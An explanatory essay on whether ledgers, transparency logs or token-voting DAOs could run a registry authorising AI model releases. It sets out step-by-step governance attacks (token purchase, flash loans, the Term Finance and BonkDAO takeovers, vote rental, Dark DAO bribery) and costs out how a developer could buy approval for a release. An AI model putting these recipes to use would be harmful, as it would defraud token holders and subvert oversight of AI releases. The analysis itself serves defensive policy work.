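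Cloud providers could do the most in the near term, because the largest models need data centres and a provider can already close an account. Their influence falls as models shrink. Gomes points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on home computers, where no provider can monitor them.

Chips with something like the flexHEG device or Buterin's signature check could in principle extend enforcement to private data centres, but they would have to stay where the registry expected them to be. According to Gomes, US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

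Courts can impose penalties much larger than any deposit and weigh evidence about theft or intent that a smart contract can't, but they usually act after the event. Legal thresholds can also miss dangerous changes. For example, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but removing the model's safeguards can take negligible computing.

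Customers have some power over companies that want to sell to them, but they don't fully control their own staff. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisation suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

Gomes concludes that no single layer of control covers every threat, which seems right. But none of these enforcement points needs a ledger, because each could check a signed list on a government website, as long as its operators trusted whoever kept the list.

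### Would a transparency log be enough?

A *transparency log* is a public record to which its operator can add entries but from which it can't remove or change any without others being able to detect it. One operator can run it, with no tokens or votes. The best-known example protects web browsing. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, which ties the site's name to a public key. Companies known as certificate authorities issue these, and a careless one might give a thief a certificate in the bank's name. The Certificate Transparency project describes how public logs help to expose this:

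1. The website's owner requests a certificate from an authority.
2. The authority sends a draft, which browsers will not accept, to several logs.
3. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches the timestamps to the final certificate.
5. The browser checks for the timestamps. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
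6. Services called monitors read the logs and alert owners to certificates they did not request.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate. Logs do let a bank discover a bad certificate issued for its site. Browsers enforce logging by refusing unlogged certificates, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything.

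A log uses a *Merkle tree*, which repeatedly combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root. In Laurie and colleagues' example of seven entries, a reader needs only three other hashes to confirm that the fourth entry is present: one for the third entry, one for the first two together and one for the last three together. The reader combines them with the fourth entry's hash and compares the result with the signed root. For a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough.

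Readers can also check that the operator has not rewritten old entries. When the example log grows from four entries to seven, the operator supplies the hash for the last three. Readers combine it with the old root, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries are still there and unchanged.

Sigstore's log, Rekor, applies the same method to signatures on software and AI models. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes its purpose as preventing anyone from hiding a signature they have produced. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has adopted model signing, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). Someone still has to monitor the log. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* notes that Purdue University checks that Rekor remains append-only. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*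 (2025) describes a tool that alerts maintainers to new signatures connected with their packages.

A registry could work in much the same way. A regulator would sign each release authorisation and submit it to a log, and cloud providers would refuse to host a model without proof that the log contained its authorisation. Rival developers and journalists could watch the log for surprising entries.

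The main weakness is that a dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log. The operator could show a cloud provider a version in which entry 500 authorises a dangerous model, and show everyone else a version in which entry 500 is harmless. Each version is consistent with its own past, so both pass the checks above. Laurie and colleagues say that, because of this *split-view attack*, users must treat a log as a trusted third party.

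Independent witnesses can remove much of that need for trust. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the log has added entries without changing earlier ones. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With *M* witnesses, of whom *f* are dishonest, readers are safe from split views if they require more than (*M* + *f*)/2 signatures. For example, if two of nine witnesses are dishonest, readers should require six signatures. Any two groups of six share at least three witnesses, so at least one honest witness would have to sign both versions of the log, which it would refuse to do.

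Witnesses don't check whether the entries are true, and the protection they provide depends on how independent they are. According to transparency.dev, trusted custodians have 15 purpose-built witness devices, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network. One witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, according to a discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, another log project. Rekor's public service has been slow to adopt witnessing. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* promised to build it into the log's second version, but Sigstore later decided to keep the first version as the default for the foreseeable future.

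### When is a ledger worth the trouble?

Hinds and Torres-Arias explain in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs* why Sigstore does not use a blockchain. Public chains charge fees and require users to look after private keys, and somebody might gain majority control of the tokens or computing power. Permissioned chains avoid tokens but need gatekeepers, which in their view often defeats the purpose. They also preferred software already proven in Certificate Transparency. These reasons apply fairly well to an AI registry, although frontier developers could easily afford the fees and manage the keys.

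A public chain could also serve as one more witness, without token holders voting on the log's entries. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a prototype that sends Rekor's roots to a contract on Scroll, a network built on top of Ethereum, with proof that each root extends the last. The log remains cheap to run, and its operator would find it much harder to show different roots to different readers.

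The case for a full ledger is strongest when parties distrust each other and can't agree on an operator. Witnesses can catch an operator that changes the record, but they can't make it accept an entry. If the United States ran the log, China might fear that the operator would delay Chinese entries or shut the log down in a crisis, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese log. Each country could instead run its own log and read the other's, which would be enough for recording which models exist.

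Two governments that keep separate logs could exceed a shared limit even if both logs are accurate and complete. Suppose they agree to allow 100 very large training runs a year and have already authorised 99. If each authorises one more in its own log on the same morning, the total is 101. Members of a shared ledger agree on a single order of entries, so a contract on that ledger would accept whichever request came first and reject the other. Bitcoin solves the same problem when someone tries to spend a coin twice. A contract could also hold both governments' deposits, which neither would want to leave with the other.

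The two governments could avoid the conflict more simply by taking 50 runs each or agreeing on a neutral operator. A ledger becomes attractive if they want to trade unused runs and no such operator exists. It would settle which request was the hundredth, but the government whose request came second would still have to stop that run on its own territory.

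## How is a token vote bought?

In the token version of the example registry, anyone with enough money can decide a release, because the votes are tokens that are for sale. An attacker can buy them, borrow them against collateral, or borrow them for the length of a single transaction.

### Buying the tokens

A purchase usually goes like this:

1. The attacker works out how many votes it needs: the quorum or one more than the likely opposition, whichever is larger.
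2. It buys that many tokens, preferably slowly and through several accounts, so that other holders don't notice.
3. In many DAOs it must then delegate the tokens to an account of its own, because only delegated tokens count.
4. It submits a proposal, or waits for one it likes, and votes.
5. It sells the tokens.

Suppose the registry's token trades at $0.50, the quorum is 4 million votes, and holders of 3 million tokens oppose a release. A developer that buys 4 million tokens for $2 million meets the quorum and outvotes the opposition. If it then resells them at 80% of what it paid, it gets $1.6 million back, so the decision has cost it $0.4 million. With *T* tokens needed, a price of *P* and a resale fraction of *r*, the net cost before trading fees is

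*C* = *TP*(1 − *r*).

This treats the price as fixed, but in a *thin market*, where few tokens are on offer, a large buyer quickly pushes up the price. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a systematic survey of attacks on DAOs, measured how many tokens of 26 DAOs a buyer could get on Uniswap in March 2024. The buyer could get enough to submit a proposal in 17 of them. The available tokens exceeded the number of votes that holders usually cast in only two DAOs, and the number of delegated votes in none. The true supply was larger, because the survey could not count tokens on centralised exchanges, which match buyers and sellers outside the ledger.

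Attackers have profited from projects that people had stopped watching. Over ten hours in November 2023, someone bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned portfolio service, proposed to take over its treasury, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens. Holders narrowly voted the proposal down. Six days later another attacker tried with more tokens, and the holders didn't have enough votes to defeat the attempt. But they had an earlier proposal pending that would have permanently locked everyone out of the treasury. Neither side wanted that, so they negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

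### Borrowing them

A borrower deposits collateral with a lending service, borrows voting tokens, votes with them and returns them. If the token's price falls before then, the lender bears the loss, because the borrower owes tokens, not money. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two alleged attempts from early 2022, in which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun presumably borrowed voting tokens for MakerDAO and then for Compound, both lending services. In the MakerDAO case, he returned the tokens without voting after others noticed.

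A *flash loan* needs no collateral because it must be repaid in the same transaction. A transaction on Ethereum can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the repayment is missing, the ledger reverses the whole transaction, including the loan. A contract can therefore lend a large sum to a stranger.

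Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to keep a stable price, lost about $182 million this way in April 2022. It gave votes to people who deposited assets, and it had an emergency rule. According to Halborn, a security firm, two-thirds of the votes could put a proposal into effect after only 24 hours. The attack took these steps:

1. The attacker deposited enough to qualify as a proposer and submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets, presenting it as a donation to Ukraine.
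2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. In a single transaction, the attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion, deposited the money and so gained two-thirds of the votes.
4. Still in that transaction, the attacker invoked the emergency rule, took the assets and repaid the loan.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the attacker's profit at $76 million. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that the contract was vulnerable because it counted the votes an account held at that instant. The project admitted that it "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of support, according to The Paypers. The 24-hour wait gave little protection because the attacker needed no votes until the wait ended.

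The example registry counts account balances from when voting opened, so a flash loan would not work, but an ordinary loan would. The table compares the costs of 4 million votes, using invented but fairly ordinary rates.

| Route | Attacker's own money | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, with resale at 80% | $2 million | $400,000 |
| One-day loan at 10% a year | Collateral of perhaps $3 million | About $550 |
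| Flash loan with a 0.1% fee | The fee | $2,000, if the contract counts votes at that instant |

Borrowing tokens is far cheaper than buying them, where borrowing is possible. But an attacker can borrow only what other holders have offered to lend, and a registry token might have no lending market.

### Compound, July 2024

Large, well-known DAOs have been taken by surprise too, though it is harder to do. In July 2024 a group asked Compound's DAO to move 499,000 of its COMP tokens, then worth $25 million, into an investment vault. According to OpenZeppelin's *Web3 Security Auditor's 2024 Rewind*, the proposers would also have received the tokens' voting power. The tokens were 5% of the total supply and turnout was usually 4 to 5%, so the proposal would have given the group about as many extra votes as all voters normally cast.

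Pahari and colleagues reconstructed the preparations from the ledger. Over four months, 29 accounts received roughly 560,000 tokens from four centralised exchanges. (The study's total is 563,790, but its figures for the individual exchanges add up to 561,288.) The group borrowed another 118,089 through Compound. It held over 680,000 tokens in all, but members of Compound's forum suspected it of having about 325,000.

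The group lost its first two votes. Fewer people voted against it each time, probably because they expected the next attempt to fail too. With 34 minutes left in the third vote, the proposal had 118,600 votes in favour. Over the next 26 minutes, accounts cast 563,591 more, over 82% of the final 682,191. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, and opponents had eight minutes to respond after the last of the late votes.

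At around $50 each, the tokens used to vote in favour were worth about $34 million, more than the proposal asked for. The plan could still make financial sense because the buyers kept their tokens.

The victory ended when a trader known as Humpy agreed to a truce and returned the tokens, according to BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control*. Compound's DAO then voted to appoint a vetoer.

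### Term Finance and BonkDAO, 2026

The attack on Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, cost very little. Term pooled customers' deposits in *vaults*, each with its own DAO. Depositors received shares but could vote only after exchanging ("wrapping") them for a separate voting token, and almost nobody did. The main vault had about 2,838 shares, but Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* reports that it had only 0.05 voting tokens, all held by a single account.

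On 17 August 2026 the attacker put 0.5 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, into that vault and wrapped the shares. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) calculates that this gave the attacker 90.66% of the votes. Four minutes after the deposit, the attacker submitted a proposal that copied the wording of Term's routine ones, which told depositors to vote yes to *veto* a change, so anyone who followed the instructions would have voted for the theft.

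Nobody else voted. According to Sawinyh's ledger trace in *Term Finance* (2026), the attacker executed the proposal on 23 August, 12 seconds after voting closed. Its first instruction cut the vault's seven-day timelock to zero, and the later ones sent 2,841.74 ETH to the attacker. Twenty-two minutes later, a second account took about $1.68 million in a dollar-backed token from five other vaults. A $5 deposit in each of those vaults had bought every vote there.

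Term Finance lost about $8.5 million, according to estimates by PeckShield and CertiK reported in The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). BlockSec gave the same estimate. Term Labs, the developer, confirmed the attack but not the amount. The attacker spent 0.5 ETH on votes, worth around $951 according to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*. Nexus Mutual's headline figure of less than $30 leaves out the main vault.

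Sawinyh, writing a few hours after the attack, argued that the attacker had never needed a majority, as it owned only 0.017% of the vault's shares. According to BlockSec's later analysis, the attacker owned a tiny part of the vault but nearly all of the wrapped tokens used for voting, and the contract counted only those. The quorum was also based on wrapped tokens. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, reports a minimum turnout of 5% of those tokens, and about $50 worth was enough to meet it.

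Reaching a quorum in BonkDAO, which manages a treasury for the joke cryptocurrency BONK, took substantial funds. On 30 June 2026, someone submitted a proposal that promised to rebuild the DAO but also contained an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK to the submitter. According to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), the quorum was 1% of the supply, or 879.95 billion BONK. Over two days in early July, another account bought and borrowed a total of 882.1 billion. The proposal passed on 6 July with 882.4 billion votes for and 0.7 billion against. BonkDAO had no timelock, so the transaction that closed the vote also emptied the treasury.

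BonkDAO put the loss at $20 million, according to Warminsky's *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency*. Other estimates range from $19.3 million, in Rekt's *BonkDAO*, to $21.2 million, from QuillAudits. The token counts match, so the estimates probably just use different prices.

QuillAudits puts the price of the votes at about $4.4 million, but the attacker's loss was smaller. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) points out that the attacker withdrew the voting tokens afterwards. BONK had fallen about 7% by that afternoon, a loss of roughly $0.3 million on a $4.4 million stake, against a prize of $20 million.

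Other votes in 2026 were nearly as cheap as Term's. Batycka's *Moonwell hit by governance attack* reports that about $1,800 bought enough tokens to put $1.08 million at risk in Moonwell, another lending service. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that $20,200 bought control of applications holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode.

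### How many DAOs are exposed?

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents on four blockchains. Fourteen involved control of voting tokens. Nine exploited faulty code, nine took advantage of voters' habits or the websites they vote through, and four used bribery; some combined several methods. The researchers searched news, papers and social media and talked to experts, so the list probably misses many attempts that failed without attracting attention.

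Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents to see which ones different voting rules would have prevented. They counted 16, which they call "governance attacks". Six came from bugs in a voting contract, and ten were token acquisitions. Feichtinger and colleagues had counted 14 acquisitions. The newer count is lower, presumably because it excludes attacks attributed mainly to something else, such as a misleading proposal. Five of the ten acquisitions failed, in each case because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Yuan Finance also had a party with veto power, but that party didn't act and the attack succeeded.

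They then checked the contracts and documentation of their 48 DAOs for Compound's weaknesses. They had chosen the DAOs by treasury size in May 2024, leaving out any that were closed to the public or had held no vote for six months. Forty-four had no defence against a late reversal like Compound's. In fifteen, nobody could stop a malicious proposal once it had passed. Seven had both problems and let a newcomer buy votes quickly: Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex.

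Some of these DAOs may have changed their rules since then, and a DAO with all three flaws isn't necessarily worth attacking. In Feichtinger and colleagues' data for March 2024, Uniswap's treasury held only its own token, which an attack would probably devalue, whereas Ampleforth's treasury held assets other than its own token worth about five times as much as all its delegated votes.

### Do the usual defences work?

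A snapshot of balances, like the one in the example registry, would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, because flash-loaned tokens arrive too late to count. But it doesn't stop an attacker from voting with tokens bought or borrowed the day before the snapshot, and it lets the attacker sell or return them before the result is known.

A badly timed snapshot can also keep defenders from voting. Term's contract took its snapshot when the attacker submitted the proposal, so a depositor who read the proposal the next morning could have withdrawn money but not gained votes on it. The main vault's largest depositor wrapped 2,837 shares, nearly the whole vault, more than an hour after the theft. One share wrapped a week earlier would have outvoted the attacker's 0.485. The example registry's one-day voting delay would give holders some time to gather votes, though the attacker could also buy more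 that day.

Holding periods expose a buyer to the consequences of a vote for longer. Dotan and colleagues found that two proposers in Aave, a large lending service, held their tokens only while their own proposals went through. A lock-up might well have deterred them. If the registry made voters lock their tokens for a year and the price halved in that time, the developer in the example would lose $1 million instead of $0.4 million.

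Locking up tokens won't deter a buyer who profits during the lock-up. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives more votes to people who commit their tokens for longer. A token holder known as Humpy still gained 35% of those votes and used them to direct $1.8 million of Balancer's rewards to a trading pool that earned Balancer about $17,000. An AI company that expects to seek approval for a new model every few months might not mind a lock-up.

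Extending the vote when a proposal reaches its quorum late would probably have defeated the Compound group, as Pahari and colleagues argue. But another group could get around this rule by casting 4 million votes on the first day to meet the quorum, letting opponents gather 4.5 million, and adding another million in the final minute. Extending the vote whenever the result changes late would be safer, and Feichtinger and colleagues mention that Decentraland's DAO has considered something like this. On the last day of a vote, Lido, an Ethereum investment service, instead accepts only votes against the proposal. This prevents late approvals, but a group could still block a proposal at the last minute, and in an AI registry a rival might be just as happy with that.

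A higher quorum makes a vote more expensive to buy. If the registry raised its quorum from 4% to 10%, the developer would need 10 million tokens, at a net cost of $1 million. But honest proposals would have to meet the same quorum, and in Feichtinger and colleagues' sample, only about 5% of tokens were voted on average. If the registry's members could not reach 10%, they could not revoke an authorisation either.

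QuillAudits recommends setting the quorum so that buying it costs more than the treasury is worth. This rule compares the wrong numbers, because the attacker can resell the tokens and lose only the fall in their price. At BonkDAO, a quorum costing $22 million would have satisfied the rule, yet a 7% fall in price would have cost the attacker only about $1.5 million. For that fall to wipe out a $20 million gain, the stake would have to be worth about $290 million, when all the BONK in existence was worth about $400 million. Selling that much would crash the price, so the stake required is smaller, but it is probably still worth well over the value of the treasury.

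### Would anyone buy an AI release?

The attack works only if strangers can buy or borrow votes and enough other holders don't vote. The token version of the example registry allows the first by design, and turnout would probably be low enough for the second on most ballots. The multisig and the consortium do not sell seats on an exchange, so an attacker would have to target their members directly.

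The token version of the registry might be a better target than a DAO with a treasury. In a DAO, a larger treasury usually makes the token more valuable, so the price of an attack rises to some extent with the amount an attacker could take. The developer's gain from a release comes from sales outside the ledger. If the value of releasing a leading model rises from $90 million to $9 billion, the registry's token could still trade at $0.50. At a net cost of $0.4 million, an attempt to win $90 million is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than 1 in 225. For $9 billion, the chance only has to be better than 1 in 22,500.

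The developer might lose less than 20% on resale, because an unpopular release takes nothing from the registry's token holders. Someone who empties a treasury lowers the value of the tokens they still have to sell.

Holders could object that votes would become expensive if a developer badly wanted a release and a rival wanted to stop it, because the two would bid against each other. I think this would happen in some prominent cases.

 

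But buyers can hide how many tokens they hold. Members of Compound's forum suspected the group of holding less than half of what it had. Small holders also have little reason to turn down a good price, since their few tokens rarely decide a vote. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, published in *Management Science*, presents a model in which large holders can buy enough votes to profit at the expense of small ones.

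A rival could buy enough votes to block a release on much the same terms. If supporters cast 5 million votes, 5 million votes against would block the release, at a cost of $2.5 million up front and $0.5 million net. Voting does not use up the tokens, so the rival could use the same ones to block the next attempt.

An AI release is less attractive to a vote buyer than a treasury is, partly because the winner has to reveal its identity. Term's attacker funded the attack through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and could in principle stay anonymous forever. A company that sells access to a model can't, and a regulator who discovered that it had bought votes could fine it. The company could ask a friendly investor to buy the votes, but it would still be taking a risk that an anonymous thief does not.

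Attention also matters. Most of the cheapest takeovers happened in projects where few people were watching the votes. A vote on a famous new model would surely draw more voters, but votes on obscure models might not. In 2023 an attacker submitted more than 20 junk proposals over two months to Synthetify, an inactive project on the Solana blockchain. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker hid the theft in another proposal. If a registry had to hold thousands of votes on fine-tuned copies of models, someone could similarly hide a proposal to approve a copy without safeguards.

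Supporters of ledger voting rightly point out that votes don't have to be for sale. DXdao, one of the 48 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study, uses voting tokens that members cannot transfer, and its largest voter has about 5% of the votes. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has added a second chamber in which each identified citizen has one vote. If the registry did either, an attacker would have no tokens to buy or borrow, so flash loans would be useless.

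Without token voting, somebody has to decide who gets a vote and make sure that nobody registers ten times under different names. Public chains adopted token voting largely to avoid this work. It should be much easier for an AI registry, since the organisations with a strong claim to a vote are few and well known. A member could still take a bribe or hand over its signing key. A developer could also buy a member company outright, but that would take months and be hard to keep secret.

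## Who decides when few holders vote or votes are rented?

A handful of people can decide a registry's votes for everyone without buying tokens, because most token holders don't vote, some pass their votes to a delegate, and others rent them out.

### How many holders vote?

Dotan and colleagues counted the votes in three large DAOs up to 2023 and found that most tokens stayed out of most ballots.

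| DAO | Proposals | Average turnout, as a share of tokens in circulation | Proposals that passed with over 99% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 109 | 3.7% | 76% |
| Compound | 134 | 11.2% | 62% |
| Uniswap | 24 | 6.4% | 67% |

The near-unanimous results look like rubber-stamping, but these communities usually discuss a proposal before the vote, so unpopular ones may never reach a ballot.

Turnout still seems to be low. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs in October 2026. In the median DAO, recent votes used 4.3% of all existing tokens. Only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year.

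Some holders can't easily vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that 36 of 48 DAOs make holders register their tokens before voting. On average, holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens in those DAOs. Many of the rest were on exchanges or in lending contracts, which often have no way to register them. An exchange could also vote with its customers' tokens, as several did in the 2020 dispute over the Steem blockchain. Pahari and colleagues believe that Binance, the largest exchange, holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote in Lido's DAO.

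When few people vote, a large holder can win with a small share of all tokens. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of all tokens vote and the smaller voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can still defeat it. If *V* is the total number of votes cast, a holder can reverse a two-to-one result with just over *V*/4. So if 8 million tokens vote in the example registry and other voters oppose a release by two to one, someone with slightly more than 2 million can get it approved.

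### Why do small holders abstain?

Voting takes time and often requires a fee, and one small vote rarely changes the result. A holder who cares only about money will vote if *pB* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that their vote decides the result, *B* is what the holder gains from the right result, and *c* is the cost of voting.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 registry tokens, worth $500, and expects a bad release to cut their value by 10%. If she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, her vote is worth half a cent to her. The fee for voting would probably be higher, and she would also have to spend an evening reading the safety report. She has no financial reason to vote, though she might do so out of duty or because the model frightens her.

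Dotan and colleagues found that people cast fewer votes when Ethereum's fees were high, so an attacker could wait for high fees before submitting a bad proposal. Free voting solves only part of the problem, because Alice would still have to read the report. Pahari and colleagues also report that Uniswap's free preliminary polls attract more voters than its binding ballots but far fewer tokens, perhaps because large holders wait for the binding vote.

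### Does delegation spread power or concentrate it?

Delegation lets a token holder give her vote to someone who follows the issues, while she keeps her tokens and can take the vote back. Most DAOs let her choose only one delegate, and a few delegates end up with most of the delegated votes. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the largest delegate had 42% of all delegated votes and the top ten had 98%. These figures treat each account as a separate delegate, so the real concentration is higher if one person runs several accounts.

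In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the calculation was possible, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. That delegate would still need more votes in favour than against, but this may not be difficult if hardly anyone else votes. In another 11 DAOs, all the delegated votes together fell short of the quorum.

*DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) argues that delegation usually makes a DAO less centralised. It groups holders with the same interests into blocs and treats everyone who doesn't vote as one bloc. Its decentralisation score is −log<sub>2</sub>(*m*), where *m* is the largest bloc's share of the tokens. If non-voters hold 80% of the tokens, the score is 0.32. If they then split the votes of half those tokens equally among four delegates, the largest bloc falls to 40% and the score rises to 1.32.

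But the four delegates can now outvote the original voters by two to one. The non-voters had no such power before, because they didn't vote or coordinate. The delegates' shares seem more useful than the score for predicting who would decide a release.

Delegation is only one cause of concentrated voting power, and probably not the main one. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest delegates with the ten largest direct voters. Delegation added 19.5 percentage points to the top ten's share in Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, but made a negligible difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it. In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Some of these holders are insiders. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a study of 872 DAOs in which the project's own contributors could, on average, decide votes by themselves in 7.5% of cases.

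### What does a public tally do?

In 47 of the 48 DAOs, anyone can watch the count and see how each account voted. Holders who see their side winning may not bother to vote, which helps a large holder who waits until the last minutes to vote.

Public votes also encourage *herding*, in which people vote with influential members to protect their own reputations. DAO members have admitted to this in interviews. In Austgen and colleagues' model, a voter switches sides when the social penalty for dissent outweighs the benefit of getting the preferred result. An AI registry could easily have this problem, since a cloud company that rents chips to a developer might not want that developer to see it vote against a release.

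Illuvium, a video-game project, encrypts votes until the ballot closes. This hides the running tally, but individual votes become public afterwards, so a voter who fears for their reputation still has reason to vote with the majority. Permanent secrecy would protect voters better. Austgen and colleagues knew of no system that combined verifiable secret ballots with token-weighted voting when they wrote.

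### How do people rent out votes?

Alice's vote is worth half a cent to her, so she might sell it for $5. A developer could get 4 million votes from 4,000 people like her for $20,000, a twentieth of the net cost of buying and reselling the tokens. Spreading tokens more widely has mixed effects on bribery, because a briber has to reach more people but can pay each one less.

Software can do much of the work of reaching them. Paladin Lending, a vote-rental service, works like this:

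1. Holders deposit tokens in a pool.
2. Someone who wants votes pays a fee, which the pool's depositors share.
3. The service moves some tokens into a separate contract, which delegates their votes to the renter.
4. When the fee runs out, the tokens return to the pool.

Someone who rents votes never holds the tokens, so they don't need collateral as a token borrower would. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin's pools were too small for an attack that relied on them alone.

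Other holders give up their votes for convenience. Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives the most votes and the largest share of profits to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many don't want to wait that long, so they use a service called Convex. It locks the tokens for them and gives them a substitute they can sell at any time, which still earns most of the profits. Convex keeps the votes, and Pahari and colleagues found that it had 53% of Curve's votes. A similar service, Aura, had 65% in Balancer. The lock-up was supposed to give votes to people with a long-term interest in the exchange, but most of the votes have gone to an intermediary.

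A briber could also approach delegates, who may be cheaper to bribe than large holders because they don't own the tokens they vote with and so lose nothing if the price falls. But most delegates are publicly known and could lose their reputation or face prosecution.

Austgen and colleagues describe a bribe that costs almost nothing if it works. Suppose nine people have one vote each, and each would lose $10,000 if a release went ahead. A developer promises $1 to anyone who votes for it, or $10,001 if that person's vote turns out to be decisive. Whatever the others do, each voter is $1 better off accepting. If all nine accept, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays $9. The voters must believe the developer would pay the $50,005 owed if exactly five accepted, but a smart contract could assure them by holding the money. The bribe fails if enough voters refuse on principle or agree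 to refuse.

### How would a "Dark DAO" hide the bribes?

Ordinary bribery has two practical problems: other people may notice, and the voter may take the money and vote the other way. A *Dark DAO* is a program that buys votes secretly and solves both. Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype, using a blockchain called Oasis Sapphire. Its programs run in *trusted hardware*, which is designed to prevent even the computer's owner from seeing or changing what a program does. The prototype targets votes on Snapshot and works in these steps:

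1. The program creates a wallet for the voter and keeps its private key inside the trusted hardware. The voter can ask the program to sign ordinary transactions but never sees the key.
2. A briber deposits money for votes on a particular proposal.
3. The voter accepts. The program checks that it has not already signed a vote on that proposal for the voter, blocks the voter from requesting one, and pays.
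4. The program signs whatever vote the briber chooses.

This looks like a normal vote to everyone else. The voter can still use the wallet for anything else, including other ballots. At October 2023 prices, setting up the wallet and taking one bribe cost the voter about a third of a cent.

The secrecy depends on the hardware, and Austgen and colleagues did not analyze attacks on it. Sapphire also reveals who sends and receives each transaction, which could give investigators a clue. An investigator could pose as a briber to learn which accounts sold their votes, but this would cost money, and the sellers could move their tokens to new accounts. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024, but a successful one would be hard to find.

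Secret ballots alone don't stop vote buying. They normally discourage it because voters can't prove how they voted, so a buyer has no reason to trust them. Some electronic voting systems, such as Civitas and MACI, take elaborate measures to prevent such proof. But a buyer using a Dark DAO doesn't need to trust the voter, because the program has the voter's key and casts the vote itself. Secrecy would also make suspicious voting patterns harder to spot.

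One possible defence is to make voters prove that a person could have copied their whole key. A Dark DAO can't provide this proof without giving up its exclusive control over the vote. A simpler option for a registry with a few dozen voters is to have them fill in paper ballots in a private booth.

### Do token holders pay for bad decisions?

Buterin (2021), in *Moving beyond coin voting governance*, accepted that DAOs need some way to make decisions but considered coin-weighted voting dangerous. According to the news site ForkLog, he objected mainly that holders are unequal and have poorly aligned incentives, and that attackers can buy votes. He suggested limiting what a vote can change, basing votes on something other than coins, and giving voters more "skin in the game". The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that he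 still considers coin-weighted voting inefficient and easy to capture.

The usual defence of coin voting is that a foolish decision lowers the coin's price, so the holders with the most votes lose the most money. There is some evidence for this. Pahari and colleagues found that none of the DAOs in their study that make voters lock up tokens had suffered an attack by token purchase. But only 15 DAOs do so, and Humpy's profits at Balancer show that a voter with locked tokens can still exploit the other holders.

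The defence is weaker than it sounds because holders share the loss. If a decision destroys *D* dollars of token value, a holder with a fraction *s* of the tokens loses only *sD*, and will support the decision if it brings them a larger private gain. Insiders may also profit from knowing about decisions in advance. *Slaying the Dragon* cites research by Cong and colleagues, who found that the managers of DAO proposals made 9.5% more than the market through insider trading.

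The calculation leaves out harm to people who hold no tokens. At $0.50 each, the example registry's 100 million tokens are worth $50 million. Suppose a model that the holders approve helps someone cause $10 billion of damage. Even if the tokens became worthless, the holders' loss would equal only 0.5% of that damage. The token price might not fall at all, and if the registry charged a fee for each authorisation, every approval could raise it.

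Larger deposits would help somewhat, but nobody is likely to post $10 billion, and the voters who could post the most would be the large AI companies. Shareholders also vote on businesses that can hurt outsiders, which a defender of coin voting could cite, but people who live near a chemical plant rely on courts and regulators for protection, not on the shareholders' votes.

### Could voters judge an AI release?

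A registry that weighted votes by computing power instead of tokens, on the grounds that chip owners have the most at stake, would give the most votes to the companies it is supposed to govern. If three developers owned 60% of the registered chips, they could approve one another's models. Barring each company from voting on its own model wouldn't help much, since each would still want the others' votes for its own releases. They might instead block one another's releases to protect their sales, whether or not the models were safe.

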